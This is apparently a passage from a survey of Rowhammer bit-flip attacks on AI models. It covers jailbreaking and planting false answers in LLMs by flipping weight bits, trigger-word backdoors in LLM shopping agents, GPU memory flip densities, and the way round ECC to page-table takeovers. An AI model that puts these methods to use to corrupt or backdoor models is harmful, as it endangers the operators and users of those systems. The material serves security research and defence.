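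All three FP16 models passed 80% within 25 flips (Llama-3-8B reached that level at 20, then dropped slightly). At 25 flips, the FP8 models were between 3% and 17% and the INT8 models between 26% and 52%. The paper's summary gives INT8 as below 50%, but Llama-3.2-3B was slightly above that. INT8 mostly delays the attack, since all three INT8 models were above 74% by 150 flips. Only the FP8 version of Llama-3-8B resisted the attack throughout.

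The limit on how far one flip can move a weight explains much of the difference between FP16 and the 8-bit formats. It may also explain why FP8 was the most resistant. Quantization software usually scales each group so that its largest weight is near the format's maximum, which is 448 in FP8. One flip can raise an FP8 weight from 96 to 384, a change of 288. If an INT8 group covers the same range, flipping the top bit of any weight changes it by about 450. The change in FP8 depends on the weight's exponent bits, but it stays below 450 for any weight less than half the maximum, so a flip often has less effect than in INT8.

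This reasoning fails for INT4. INT4 is the coarsest of the four formats, yet two of the three INT4 models were above 80% after 25 flips. In both INT4 and INT8, flipping the top bit changes a weight by roughly the size of the largest weight in its group, so the size of the change can't explain the gap. Zahran and colleagues found that attacks on INT4 and FP16 hit similar parts of the models, but they do not say why. When Das and colleagues wrecked language models, the 4-bit versions needed more flips than the 8-bit ones, the opposite of the pattern here.

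A model can stay jailbroken after conversion to an 8-bit format. After 150 flips in FP16, Zahran and colleagues converted two of the altered models to INT8, and their ASRs stayed about the same, at 84.3% and 89.3%. Conversion to INT4 lowered them to 39.6% and 62.3%. The difficulty with INT8 is therefore in reaching the altered state by flipping single bits, and quantizing an already corrupted model to INT8 gives little protection.

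The counts also depend on the examples that guide the search. In the FP16 version of Phi-4-mini, the best attack success rate within 25 flips varied by 20.1 percentage points across four different sets of 32 examples. Larger sets gave higher final rates, so an attacker who used more examples would probably need fewer flips than the table suggests. Zahran and colleagues did not test any of these attacks in real memory.

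### Changing a weight is not the same as flipping a bit

Zahran and colleagues also ran an attack that can rewrite one whole weight at each step. Five rewrites raised the attack success rate on Phi-4-mini in FP16 to 82.4%, while five bit flips raised it only to 13.2%. But the five rewrites changed 44 bits in total, and the bit-by-bit attack reached 91.8% with 25 flips.

Rewriting 25 weights changed between 68 and 213 bits in total, depending on the model and format. In FP16, each rewritten weight had seven or eight changed bits. Rowhammer would have to flip all of them within two bytes, which is unrealistic because an attacker can rarely flip even two chosen bits in a page. Twenty-five changes are therefore a realistic number only if each change is a single bit flip.

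### *TFL*: a new answer to a chosen question

*TFL*, the 2026 attack by Guo and colleagues, makes a model give false answers to two questions that *SilentStriker* also used: who the first US president was and which mountain is the highest. The search raises the probability of the attacker's chosen names and penalises flips that harm performance on an unrelated test. It stops when the model gives the chosen name for both questions, or after 50 flips.

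The table gives the results for models with 8-bit weights. DROP tests reading comprehension, GSM8K tests mathematics, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge. The last column shows the TriviaQA score that Guo and colleagues report after 50 *PrisonBreak* flips in the same models.

| Model | Flips | DROP | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TriviaQA after *PrisonBreak* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 56% | 65% | 36% | 61% |
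| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 76% | 81% | 48% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7 | 62% | 65% | 52% | 71% |

The three models took 14, 3 and 7 flips in BF16, the 16-bit format with a longer exponent. The integers' smaller range made no difference here, partly because the search in both formats rejects flips that would take a weight out of range.

Guo and colleagues describe the effect on other prompts as small, but they don't list the scores before the attack. The comparison with *PrisonBreak* suggests a real loss of factual knowledge. If the unattacked models do at least as well on TriviaQA as the ones with *PrisonBreak* flips, *TFL* lowered their scores by at least 19 to 25 points. The Llama model's mathematics score seems to have fallen less, since Xu and colleagues measured 65.7% on GSM8K for an unattacked 8-bit version.

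The low counts also depend on the choice of false answer. Guo and colleagues picked names whose first token was already among the model's 20 most likely choices at that point. They then tried unrelated names in the BF16 version of Qwen3-8B.

| Question | Related answer | Flips | Unrelated answer | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First president | William Henry Harrison | 1 | Sakiko | 8 |
| Highest mountain | Mount Chimborazo | 3 | Mount Anon | 14 |
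| Both at once | both of the above | 4 | both of the above | 32 |

The unrelated names had to rise further in probability. Before the attack, the search's loss was 7.5 for "William Henry Harrison", a typical probability of about 1 in 1,800 for each target token, and 15.4 for "Sakiko", or about 1 in 5 million. The 32 flips for both unrelated names also did more damage, lowering the GSM8K score from 81% to 60% and the TriviaQA score from 48% to 32%.

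These results come from flips in the model's last layer, which computes the score of each possible token. When the search could use every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it needed 4 flips instead of 13, but the model then scored zero on GSM8K. Protecting the last layer of the 8-bit Qwen3-8B raised the number of flips needed from 4 to 17 but did not stop the attack. An older way of ranking bits needed 8 to 41 flips to produce the related answers and failed to produce the unrelated ones within 50 flips.

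The evidence from hardware is limited. Guo and colleagues mapped about 5.5 million flippable bits for their Rowhammer tests, but they report no separate results for hammered models, such as how many planned flips succeeded or how the models scored afterwards.

### Chosen actions in agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and can use tools such as a shop's search page. In *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) inserted backdoors into six 8-bit models that act as shopping agents. When a request contained an ordinary word such as "sneakers", the agent recommended the attacker's chosen brand.

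With 50 simulated flips, this worked on 92.6% to 99.2% of requests with the trigger word, and the agents gave their usual result on at least 90% of other requests. When the word appeared only in text that the agent read partway through the task, the success rate ranged from 22.2% to 94.4%, probably because the word has less influence in a longer text. Backdoors in image classifiers can need far fewer flips because the attacker designs the trigger to suit the flips, whereas here the trigger has to be a word that customers already use.

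### How far the curves can be compared

*PrisonBreak* and the study of four number formats have one directly comparable result, from attacks on Llama-3-8B in FP16 scored with HarmBench's judge. After 20 flips, their success rates were 86.8% and 80.5%, which is reasonable agreement for two different searches. Their INT8 results are also consistent, with 36.5% for Vicuna in one study and 26% to 52% for three newer models after 25 flips in the other.

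*TFL* should not be plotted on the same graph because it reports only whether the answers to two questions changed. Its curve would be a single step at the flip where both change, and Guo and colleagues give no success rate over a larger set of questions. Its four flips in Qwen3-8B are therefore not evidence that false answers are easier to produce than jailbreaks. The attack on agents has a curve that levels off at about 40 flips in Llama-3.1-8B, but that curve measures how reliably one trigger word works.

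## How many bits can be flipped in graphics memory, 2025 to 2026

Large models usually run on graphics processors, so their weights sit in the graphics card's own memory rather than the computer's main memory. Workstation cards commonly use GDDR6, a kind of DRAM built to move a lot of data quickly. The top data-centre accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips.

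The first Rowhammer flips on a separate graphics card came in 2025, at about 16 per GB of GDDR6. A year later, the highest figure was over 377,000.

### Eight flips in four banks

*GPUHammer* tested an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6. Hammering four of its 384 banks for 30 hours each produced eight flips. Taking a GB as 8 billion bits, that is 0.002 flippable bits per million in those banks.

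The weakest cells flipped after 12,300 activations of a neighbouring row, close to the 10,000 for DDR4. Few bits flipped because hammering from a graphics processor is slow. Each memory access takes about 300 nanoseconds, compared with about 60 on an ordinary processor, and the card refreshes every row about every 23 milliseconds. The researchers still reached 393,000 activations between refreshes by making many accesses in parallel. But the card's TRR can track 16 rows per bank, so they had to spread those activations over as many as 24 rows. That left about 16,400 activations per row, enough to flip only the weakest cells.

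Even so, these few flips were enough to damage a model. The researchers tried four of the eight on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights, making 50 attempts per model with a different weight under the flip each time. Two of the flips could set a weight's top exponent bit, and one of these cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.3% to 0.08%. That was the worst result of the 50 attempts, but with the same flip, eight attempts were enough to bring the average relative accuracy loss across the five models above 99%. The other two flips hit mantissa bits and always lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

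### Twenty-five cards

Hu and colleagues got more flips from the same type of card by hammering the rows on both sides of the victim row. In six weak cells, this reduced the activations needed from about 13,000 of one row to 8,500 of each neighboring row. They also hammered six banks at once, which tripled the flips per hour.

They tested 25 cards for six hours each. Of the 17 A6000s, 16 had flips, while none of the eight newer RTX 6000 Ada cards did. The 16 vulnerable cards had 233 to 4,051 flips per GB (0.03 to 0.5 per million bits), with 1.17 to 20.5 flips per hour. The average was 1,032 per GB, compared with 44 when Hu and colleagues ran *GPUHammer*'s method on their cards.

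These densities come from small samples. The most vulnerable card produced 123 flips in six hours (20.5 per hour), which at 4,051 flips per GB implies that the test covered only about 30 MB. The least vulnerable card produced seven flips in the same time. On what seems to be one of the same cards, a full sweep of four banks produced 379 flips, or 758 per GB, less than half the 1,859 per GB from its six-hour sample.

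Of those 379 flips, 347 went from 0 to 1, the direction that does most damage to floating-point weights.

Two other attacks from 2026 produced fewer flips on the A6000. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues flipped 202 bits on the A6000 and 1,171 on the RTX 3060, a common desktop card, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*. The A6000 result works out at 18 flips per GB. The usual RTX 3060 has 12 GB of memory, so its density was at least 98 per GB, and higher if they hammered only part of the card. The other attack, GPUBreach, reached 45 per GB on the A6000.

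### From thousands per GB to hundreds of thousands

Lin and colleagues developed GPUThor, an attack that avoids triggering TRR while activating the rows next to the victim row up to 110,000 times between refreshes, 6.6 times as often as *GPUHammer* did. They tested one card of each of four models with error correction off, hammering four banks per card for 24 hours each.

| Attack | Card | Flips per GB | Per million bits |
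|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | RTX A6000 | 16 | 0.002 |
| GeForge (Wan and colleagues) | RTX A6000 | 18 | 0.002 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | 0.006 |
| GDDRHammer (Hu and colleagues) | 16 RTX A6000s | 233 to 4,051 | 0.03 to 0.5 |
| GPUThor (Lin and colleagues) | RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 9.1 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 9.4 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 14 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 47 |

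The highest of these densities is in the same range as those of vulnerable DDR4 modules, such as the 37.4 per million that Abumandour and colleagues measured.

Lin and colleagues report an improvement of up to 23,500 times, but that figure compares GPUThor's count on an A5000 with *GPUHammer*'s original count on an A6000. When they ran both methods on the same cards, GPUThor produced 2,602 times as many flips on the A6000 and 143 times as many on the A5000. The A5000 was more prone to flips, and the older method had already found 658 in it. The A6000s that Hu and colleagues tested differed by a factor of 17, so a single A5000 may not be typical of its model either.

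A 6.6-fold increase in activations produced 2,602 times as many flips, which fits the earlier finding that flips grow as a power of the activation count, here about the fourth power. The lowest threshold on a card is a poor guide to its total number of flips. The A5000 had by far the most flips, yet its weakest cell needed 15,800 activations, the highest minimum of the four cards.

The direction of the flips may also vary. More than half of GPUThor's flips appeared when the victim rows held only 1s, so those flips were 1→0. The card that Hu and colleagues swept had a strong bias towards 0→1 flips.

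A language model with eight billion 16-bit weights (16 GB) would have about 256 flippable bits at the 2025 density and about 1.8 million at GPUThor's density on the A6000. Finding them is also much faster, at about one new flip per second on the A5000 compared with one every three minutes on the best card tested by Hu and colleagues.

### One flip in a page table

Some attackers can flip bits in a graphics card's page tables instead of in the weights. These tables, which are kept in the card's memory, record where each program's data is physically stored and so determine what each program can reach. A flip in the right part of a page table can redirect an entry to memory that the program should not be able to change. If that memory holds another page table, the program can edit its own permissions and gain write access to everything on the card, including the weights.

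An attacker with that access can use ordinary write instructions to change any number of bits in the weights, in either direction and at any position. A backdoor that needs 1,475 flips, or seven flips in a single weight, is then no harder to install than one that needs a single flip, so a defence that only raises the number of flips an attack needs gives no protection. A check that compares the weights with a trusted copy could still detect the change, provided the attacker cannot alter the check or the copy.

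Hu and colleagues found that 9.2% of the flips they observed were usable in their attack, so an attacker needs about 11 flips on average to get a usable one. At the rates they measured, that takes about half an hour on the most vulnerable card and nine hours on the least vulnerable. Once a usable flip had been mapped, the attack took an average of 63 seconds to gain access to all of the card's memory and the computer's main memory. They demonstrated the attack by changing a secret value belonging to another program, not a model's weights.

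GeForge, GPUBreach and GPUThor also used page-table flips to take control of the computer. On the A6000, the whole attack took Lin and colleagues almost 22 hours with *GPUHammer*'s method, nearly all of it spent preparing and searching for a usable flip. With GPUThor it took about a minute. A higher flip density mainly saves the attacker time in these attacks, whereas in a direct attack on the weights it also determines which changes are possible.

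As with main memory, the attacker must be able to run programs on the victim's machine, so someone who can only send prompts to a model cannot use these methods.

### Why error correction seemed sufficient

In July 2025, after *GPUHammer*, NVIDIA advised customers to switch on ECC. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, the advice covered workstation and data-centre cards from several generations. AMD responded to *GPUHammer* by pointing to the ECC available for its GDDR6 memory. On the A6000, ECC uses about 6% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

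The advice made sense because all eight of *GPUHammer*'s flips were isolated, and ECC repairs an isolated flip. NVIDIA doesn't publish the details of its error-correcting code, but Lin and colleagues worked out from its behaviour that the A6000 stores one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. They describe it as working like standard ECC, which corrects any single flip and detects any double flip. Doing both for 128 data bits takes at least nine check bits, and one byte has only eight, so either the layout is slightly different or some double flips go undetected.

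If n flips fall at random among W words, about n²/2W words will get two, so the number of double flips grows with the square of the total. The four banks that *GPUHammer* tested contain about 34 million words, so eight flips had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of producing a pair. With GPUThor's totals, the same formula gives dozens or hundreds of pairs, close to what Lin and colleagues found with ECC off.

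| Card | Flips in four banks | Double flips expected at random | Double flips found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 10 | 13 |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 10 | 15 |
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 49 | 53 |
| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 266 | 306 |

The A5000 also had two triple flips, compared with about 0.5 expected if the flips were scattered at random. An attack that doubles the number of flips should therefore produce about four times as many double flips and eight times as many triple flips.

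### Hammering with ECC switched on

Lin and colleagues could test ECC only on their own A6000, because the cloud provider of the other three cards did not let them enable it. In four banks, they produced 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, about one per hour of hammering. That is more than the 53 double flips they found with ECC off, perhaps because they hammered each bank for longer.

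Each of these errors stops every program on the card, which then needs a reset. An attacker can therefore take a model offline with one double flip, wherever it falls, but gains little if the goal is to change the model's answers, because the model stops running almost at once. The damaged data remains readable for up to 10 milliseconds before the card ends the programs. The card also tries to repair the data but makes the damage worse, leaving 2 to 13 wrong bits per error, about five on average.

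After an uncorrectable error, the card replaces the affected row with a spare at the next reset. This leaves the attacker with one fewer weak row, but each bank has only eight spares. On the A6000, one bank ran out of spares within 18 hours.

Triple flips are more useful for changing a model unnoticed. The card's ECC treats a triple flip as a single one and flips a fourth bit, leaving four wrong bits without causing a crash. Lin and colleagues found one such error in the four banks. If that rate held across all 384 banks, the card would have about 100, though an estimate from a single event could be far off. The four wrong bits would all fall within 16 bytes, or eight 16-bit weights, and the attacker could not choose their positions freely. ECC therefore still makes a precise attack on the weights much harder.

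ECC protects page tables less well, because an attacker needs only one usable error. The silent error and 26 of the 94 detected errors were usable, and Lin and colleagues used such errors to take control of the computer with ECC on. Finding the bits without triggering the card's repairs took about four days, compared with under a minute of searching with ECC off. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports this takeover for all four cards, but the researchers demonstrated it only on the A6000.

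*Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* proposes several stronger error-correcting codes that reduce the risk of silent errors by up to five orders of magnitude compared with the usual codes. However, they rely on the tendency of radiation-induced errors to cluster in predictable patterns. GPUThor's double flips are spread almost at random, so these codes may help less against Rowhammer.

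### What NVIDIA now advises

NVIDIA issued a new security notice on August 21, 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, summarises it for the people who run its machines. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but no longer treats it as a complete defence. It also advises customers to:

- switch on the IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach
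- watch for memory errors, unexpected resets and replaced rows
- review how customers share cards
- use data-centre products where security matters most.

A driver update alone does not fix the problem.

The IOMMU protects the rest of the computer better than it protects a model. It controls the card's access to main memory, but the weights of a running model are usually in the card's own memory. An attacker who controls the card's page tables can reach those weights whether the IOMMU is on or off. The IOMMU does not always protect the rest of the computer either. GDDRHammer and GeForge took control of the computer only with the IOMMU off, but GPUBreach did so with it on, as did GPUThor when it used the silent triple flip.

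Monitoring can also miss an attack. Lin and colleagues point out that a triple flip does not cause the card to replace a row, and that the card's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand. An operator could still notice an attacker who needs thousands of flips to get one silent error, because the attacker will usually cause many corrected errors and some crashes first.

### Cards with no flips

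Researchers have tried and failed to flip bits on several other NVIDIA cards.

| Card | Memory | Extent of the test |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | HBM2e | Four banks, 30 hours each (*GPUHammer*) |
| RTX 3080, laptop version | GDDR6 | Four banks, 30 hours each (*GPUHammer*); 1 GB (Lin and colleagues) |
| Eight RTX 6000 Ada cards | GDDR | Six hours each (Hu and colleagues) |
| A10, L4, L40 and Ada workstation cards | GDDR6 | 1 GB of each (Lin and colleagues) |
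| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | 1 GB (Lin and colleagues) |
| A30 | HBM2 | 1 GB (Lin and colleagues) |

One of the 17 A6000s that Hu and colleagues tested belongs on this list as well.

The A10 is puzzling because it has the same processor design and type of memory as three of the cards that GPUThor hammered successfully. Lin and colleagues suggest that its memory chips may have sturdier cells or a different version of TRR. If the difference is in TRR, another way of hammering could still work, as happened with DDR4. They also suggest that some GDDR6X cards may use refresh management, a newer feature that gives the memory extra time to refresh rows when activity is high.

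### High-bandwidth memory

The failed tests on the A100 and A30 are the only direct evidence from these studies about HBM on working cards. They do not show that HBM cells are immune, because earlier researchers flipped bits in HBM2 on test boards after about 20,000 activations. That is more than GDDR6 needs but well below the 110,000 that GPUThor reached on GDDR6.

An attacker on a working card also has to deal with HBM's built-in defences. The A100, the newer H100 and their successors have on-die ECC, which could have hidden isolated flips in the A100 test. HBM3, which the H100 uses, has 32 check bits for every 272 bits of data, nearly twice the A6000's ratio of 8 for every 128. *GPUHammer* predicts that on-die ECC will make attacks harder but not impossible, because several flips in one word can defeat it.

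Some data-centre cards can also divide their memory so that different customers never share a bank, which prevents one customer from hammering the rows next to another's weights. According to NVIDIA, error containment on newer cards ends only the affected program and stops the damaged data from spreading. This makes it harder to crash other customers' programs with a double flip, but a triple flip that the card treats as a corrected error would not trigger containment.

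GPUHammer, GDDRHammer and GPUThor did not test the H100 or any of its successors, so they report no flip density for the hardware that runs many of the largest models.

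## Whether the flips land on the right bits, 2026

An attacker can use flippable bits in memory only if the right part of a model can be stored in some of them and the other, collateral flips in the same pages don't spoil the attack. Two papers from 2026 study these conditions. Abumandour and colleagues (November) calculate the odds of finding cells for planned flips and present CoarseHammer, an attack that can use a flip at any bit in a few sensitive groups of parameters. Roy and colleagues (August) measure the effect of collateral flips and present ROBBIN, a backdoor attack that uses them.

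### The odds of placing exact bits

Suppose an attacker has templated m physical pages and needs to flip r specific bits, each in a different page of weights. Abumandour and colleagues assume that every cell is flippable with the same probability p, independently of the others. A physical page can hold only one page of weights at a time, so they divide the physical pages equally among the r bits, which gives each bit m/r candidate pages.

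One candidate has no flippable cell at the required position with probability 1 − p. None of the m/r candidates has one with probability (1 − p)^(m/r). All r bits need at least one suitable candidate, so the chance of placing the whole set is

P_exact = (1 − (1 − p)^(m/r))^r

In 1 GiB of memory, m is 262,144. At 0.01 flippable bits per million, p is 10⁻⁸, and the probability of hitting one specific bit is 0.0026. The 2019 Bit-Flip Attack needs an average of 28 bits on a ResNet-20, and the probability of hitting 28 specific bits is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹³.

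For the 37.4 per million that the researchers measured on their server, the same formula gives a probability of 0.009 that ten bits land and 10⁻¹⁵ that 28 bits land. With 16 GiB templated, the probability for 28 bits is 0.9. These three figures are calculated from the model, not experimental results, and they depend heavily on two simplifications.

Dividing the memory in advance makes the attack look much harder than it is. An attacker with a map can consider every physical page for every planned bit. Yao and colleagues did this in *DeepHammer*, starting with the pages of weights that had the fewest suitable locations. If the planned bits have different positions in their pages, they seldom need the same physical page, and the probability is close to (1 − (1 − p)^m)^r.

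The formula also ignores which way each cell flips, which makes the attack look easier than it is. On the server, about half of the flippable cells flipped in each direction, so only about half can flip a given bit in the direction the attack needs. The table shows the effect of correcting the first simplification alone, then both.

| Flippable bits per million | Memory | Exact bits | Memory divided in advance | Whole map available | Whole map, one useful direction |
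|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 GiB | 1 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 | 0.0013 |
| 0.01 | 1 GiB | 28 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹³ | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 2 × 10⁻⁸¹ |
| 37.4 | 1 GiB | 10 | 0.009 | 0.999 | 0.93 |
| 37.4 | 1 GiB | 28 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.998 | 0.81 |
| 37.4 | 16 GiB | 28 | 0.9 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

On memory like the server's, an attacker can therefore realistically place a few dozen exact bits in separate pages. This fits the simulations in *PrisonBreak*, which could always place sets of up to 25 bits when 20 bits per million were flippable. On memory with very few flippable bits, an attacker has almost no chance of placing a long list of exact bits under any version of the formula.

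Where the planned bits lie matters as much as how many there are. If 37.4 bits per million can flip, 1 GiB of memory has about five physical pages that can flip a given position in a given direction, so an attack that needs the same flip in ten different pages will usually fail. The chance that 1 GiB contains a page that can flip two specific bits in the required directions is about one in 11,000. In hammering tests on denser memory, *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* always found a suitable page for one bit in a 128 MB map, but never found one for several bits with set positions and directions.

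### How real cells depart from the model

Flippable cells are unevenly spread in real memory. *A Deeper Look into RowHammer's Sensitivities* (2021) counted flips by column (position along a row) across 24,000 rows in modules from four manufacturers. In three of the modules, 28%, 31% and 10% of the columns had no flips, while fewer than 1% had more than 100. In the fourth, every column had at least six.

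A weight bit keeps its position within its page, so it can fall in only a few columns. If none of those columns has flippable cells, templating more memory does not help. If 5% of the positions in a page are unusable for this reason, a random set of 28 bits avoids all of them only 24% of the time, even with unlimited memory. An attacker who can substitute other bits avoids this problem.

The direction of the flips also follows a pattern. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* describes tests on 128 rows from each of several DDR4 modules. When only one neighbouring row was hammered, positions that flipped from 0 to 1 alternated with positions that flipped from 1 to 0, and the pattern repeated every 64 or 512 bits. A position that flips the wrong way for the attacker in one row will therefore tend to do so in other rows, unless the attacker hammers the neighbouring row on the other side. Hammering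 both sides gives flips in both directions. The 0→1 flips appear after fewer activations, but after many activations more cells flip from 1 to 0. The even split on one server may therefore not hold with more or fewer activations.

Flippable cells also cluster. Yao and colleagues found that over 60% of the pages with any flippable cells had at least two. If 35,000 to 47,000 cells were scattered at random over the 65,536 pages of a bank, the share would be only 24% to 32%. Clustering has little effect on the chance of placing one bit per page, but it makes the chosen page more likely to produce collateral flips.

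An accurate map of which bits can be flipped may become outdated after a reboot. In the *DeepHammer* tests, some reboots reversed the direction in which cells flipped, because the memory controller scrambles data using a random number chosen at start-up. The cells' positions stayed the same, so Yao and colleagues only had to retest the direction in the pages they wanted to use.

A single pass over the memory also misses some cells that can flip. *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)* (2026) reports 1,000 rounds of testing on 11 modules. In one module, 48.1% of the flip positions appeared only after the first round. These tests used mild hammering, chosen so that about 90% of rows would not flip, and stronger hammering gives more repeatable results. An attacker cannot target a cell that the pass missed, and that cell can flip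 unexpectedly during the attack.

### Why CoarseHammer can use almost any flip

CoarseHammer avoids most of these difficulties because it doesn't need to flip exact bits. It targets the small groups of parameters that 8-bit models store at higher precision. In image classifiers, these are mainly biases stored as 32-bit integers.

Flipping bit k of such an integer changes the bias by s × 2ᵏ, where s is the bias's scale. The size of the change does not depend on the stored value, so the attacker doesn't need to know that value. If the stored number is 1,000, flipping bit 20 changes it by about a million. The layer then adds the wrong bias to every output of one filter, for every image.

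Abumandour and colleagues compared random flips in biases and in 8-bit weights across six classifiers. Flips in a typical group of biases caused 65 to 12,000 times as much squared change in the model's scores as flips in a typical group of weights. In ResNet18, a flip in the high-precision parameters changed a median of 54% of the network's internal values by more than a tenth, compared with 1% for a flip in the 8-bit weights.

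The attacker needs the network's layout to find these parameters, but not its weights, gradients or any test images. CoarseHammer prioritizes small groups of parameters that many parts of the network use. In language models, it targets the weights of normalization layers, which rescale values between other layers, and the biases of attention layers. These are usually floats, and many of their bits are mantissa bits, which do little damage when flipped, so language models need more flips.

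The odds of landing at least one useful flip follow from the same model of memory. Suppose the attacker can use any of L target bits spread over C pages, with m/C candidate physical pages for each. If one page holds L₁ target bits, a candidate has no flippable cell under any of them with probability (1 − p)^L₁, and all m/C candidates fail with probability (1 − p)^(mL₁/C). Multiplying over all C pages adds up the target bits in the exponent, so

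P_any = 1 − (1 − p)^(mL/C)

When P_any is small, it is about L/C times the chance of placing one exact bit, where L/C is the average number of target bits per page. With 1 GiB templated at 0.01 flippable cells per million, P_any is between 0.948 and 1.000 for the six classifiers. The lowest value is for a classifier with about 1,100 target bits per page, or 35 biases. If only half of the flippable cells go in a useful direction, 0.948 falls to about 0.77, still about 600 times the chance of placing one exact bit under the same condition.

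P_any is the chance of landing one flip, which may not be enough to ruin the model. It also shows why the number of flips needed doesn't by itself determine how hard an attack is. On sparse memory, an attack that needs four flips among thousands of acceptable bits is far easier than one that needs a single exact bit.

### How many landed flips CoarseHammer needs

Abumandour and colleagues simulated attacks in which every chosen bit flipped, to measure the number of flips separately from their placement. They ran the attack 1,000 times on each of ten models, choosing bits at random from the target parameters and testing accuracy as the flips accumulated. A run succeeded if accuracy fell to what the model would score by always giving the most common answer. They allowed up to 32 flips per run for the six classifiers and 64 for the four language models.

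Between 81.5% and 100% of the runs succeeded, depending on the model. For every classifier, at least 89.8% did. The median was 4 flips for ResNet18 and 14 for ResNet50, the hardest classifier. The hardest language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, took a median of 24. These medians are slightly low because they leave out failed runs.

Random flips spread over all of a model's parameters did far less. Up to 64 of them hardly changed the median accuracy of most models. The exception among the classifiers was DS-CNN, a tiny speech model that stores 9.7% of its bits in 32-bit parameters. Random flips reduced its accuracy to chance in 33.4% of runs.

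They also ruined the language models in up to 12.5% of runs, which is more than flips in the high-precision parameters can explain. Those parameters hold less than 0.04% of the bits, so 64 random flips would hit one or more of them in at most about 2.5% of runs. The most likely explanation is damage to the scales, which the 8-bit format stores alongside each block of weights. One damaged scale changes every weight in its block. Abumandour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Gongye and Fei, who found that a single flip in a scale could disable a quantized model on another kind of chip.

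Storing the weights in fewer bits gave little protection, because the target parameters stayed at high precision. The attack succeeded in 94.6% to 98.7% of runs on ResNet8 and ResNet18 with 6-bit or 4-bit weights. On Llama-3.2-3B it succeeded in 96% of runs in both formats.

Further training gave some protection. The researchers trained the six classifiers for another 50 rounds, flipping up to four bits at the start of each round. Four of the models still fell to guessing level in every run, after a median of at most 18 flips. ResNet18 fell to that level in 92% of runs and ResNet50 in 44%, because training repaired part of the damage between flips. An attacker targeting a model that keeps learning therefore needs enough flips per round of training as well as enough in total.

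### Earlier attacks on sparse memory

The researchers then used simulated memory to compare CoarseHammer with three earlier attacks. They tested six classifiers at four flip densities, with 400 random 1 GiB maps for each combination. In these simulations, any physical page could hold any page of the model, without the equal division in the formula.

At the lowest density, 0.01 flippable bits per million, 1 GiB contains about 86 of them. CoarseHammer still reduced some models to guessing in up to 84% of runs, while the other attacks never succeeded. At the three higher densities, CoarseHammer had the highest success rate for every model.

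The Bit-Flip Attack failed at every density because it selects its bits before taking the map into account, and too few of those bits had suitable cells in the simulated memory. When every chosen bit could flip, it needed 6 to 19 flips on four of the models, compared with a median of 2 to 4 for CoarseHammer.

Yao and colleagues designed *DeepHammer* to search only among bits that the memory can flip, and at the two lowest densities it landed more flips than CoarseHammer on every model. But most of the available cells stored unimportant 8-bit weights. The number of flips landed is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength unless we also know which parameters they hit.

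The result may not hold for larger classifiers. The original *DeepHammer* search wrecked AlexNet (61 million weights) and VGG-11 (132 million weights) with a map almost as sparse. The largest network in this comparison has 23.5 million weights.

B3FA, the attack that needs only part of the weights, made up to 32 flips but reduced only ResNet8 to guessing, and did so in at most 2% of runs. The strict goal of reducing a network to guessing and the cap of 32 flips partly explain this poor result, since even the 20 flips that Ghavami and colleagues reported for MobileNetV2 left its accuracy well above guessing.

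### CoarseHammer on a real server

On the server, the attacker had templated 256 MiB of memory and prepared up to 128 physical pages with useful flips. The operating system placed the model's parameters slightly differently each time it loaded the model, so the attacker hammered all the prepared pages without knowing which part of the model was in each. The table gives averages per load with 32 prepared pages.

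| Model | Pages with target bits | Target pages on prepared memory | Landed flips | Median accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 9.0 | 7.3 | 3.0 | 11.1% | 11.2% |
| ResNet18 | 18.5 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 10.1% | 11.2% |
| ResNet50 | 50.4 | 27.2 | 10.0 | 13.4% | 11.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 124.2 | 23.5 | 2.5 | 11.5% | 11.2% |
| MobileNetV1 | 22.4 | 15.4 | 5.3 | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| DS-CNN | 10.5 | 9.5 | 2.4 | 9.0% | 9.6% |
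| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 142 | 31.7 | 129.7 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 289 | 30.3 | 124.8 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 227 | 31.2 | 128.5 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 259 | 31.5 | 129.7 | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The language models received about 130 flips each, far more than in the simulations, where the median was 24 or fewer. Their normalization weights fill whole pages, so nearly every flip in a prepared page hits a target. The total of 130 reflects how many flips this memory could supply, and the models would probably have failed with fewer.

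With four prepared pages, ResNet18, ResNet50 and the four language models each received at least one flip in 98.9% or more of their loads. ResNet8, DS-CNN and DenseNet121 received a flip in fewer than half of their loads, because their target parameters take up only small parts of each page. Preparing more pages helps only until every target page has been placed on one. For ResNet18, the average number of flips rose from 3.6 with four prepared pages to 13.9 with 32, and was 13.7 with 128.

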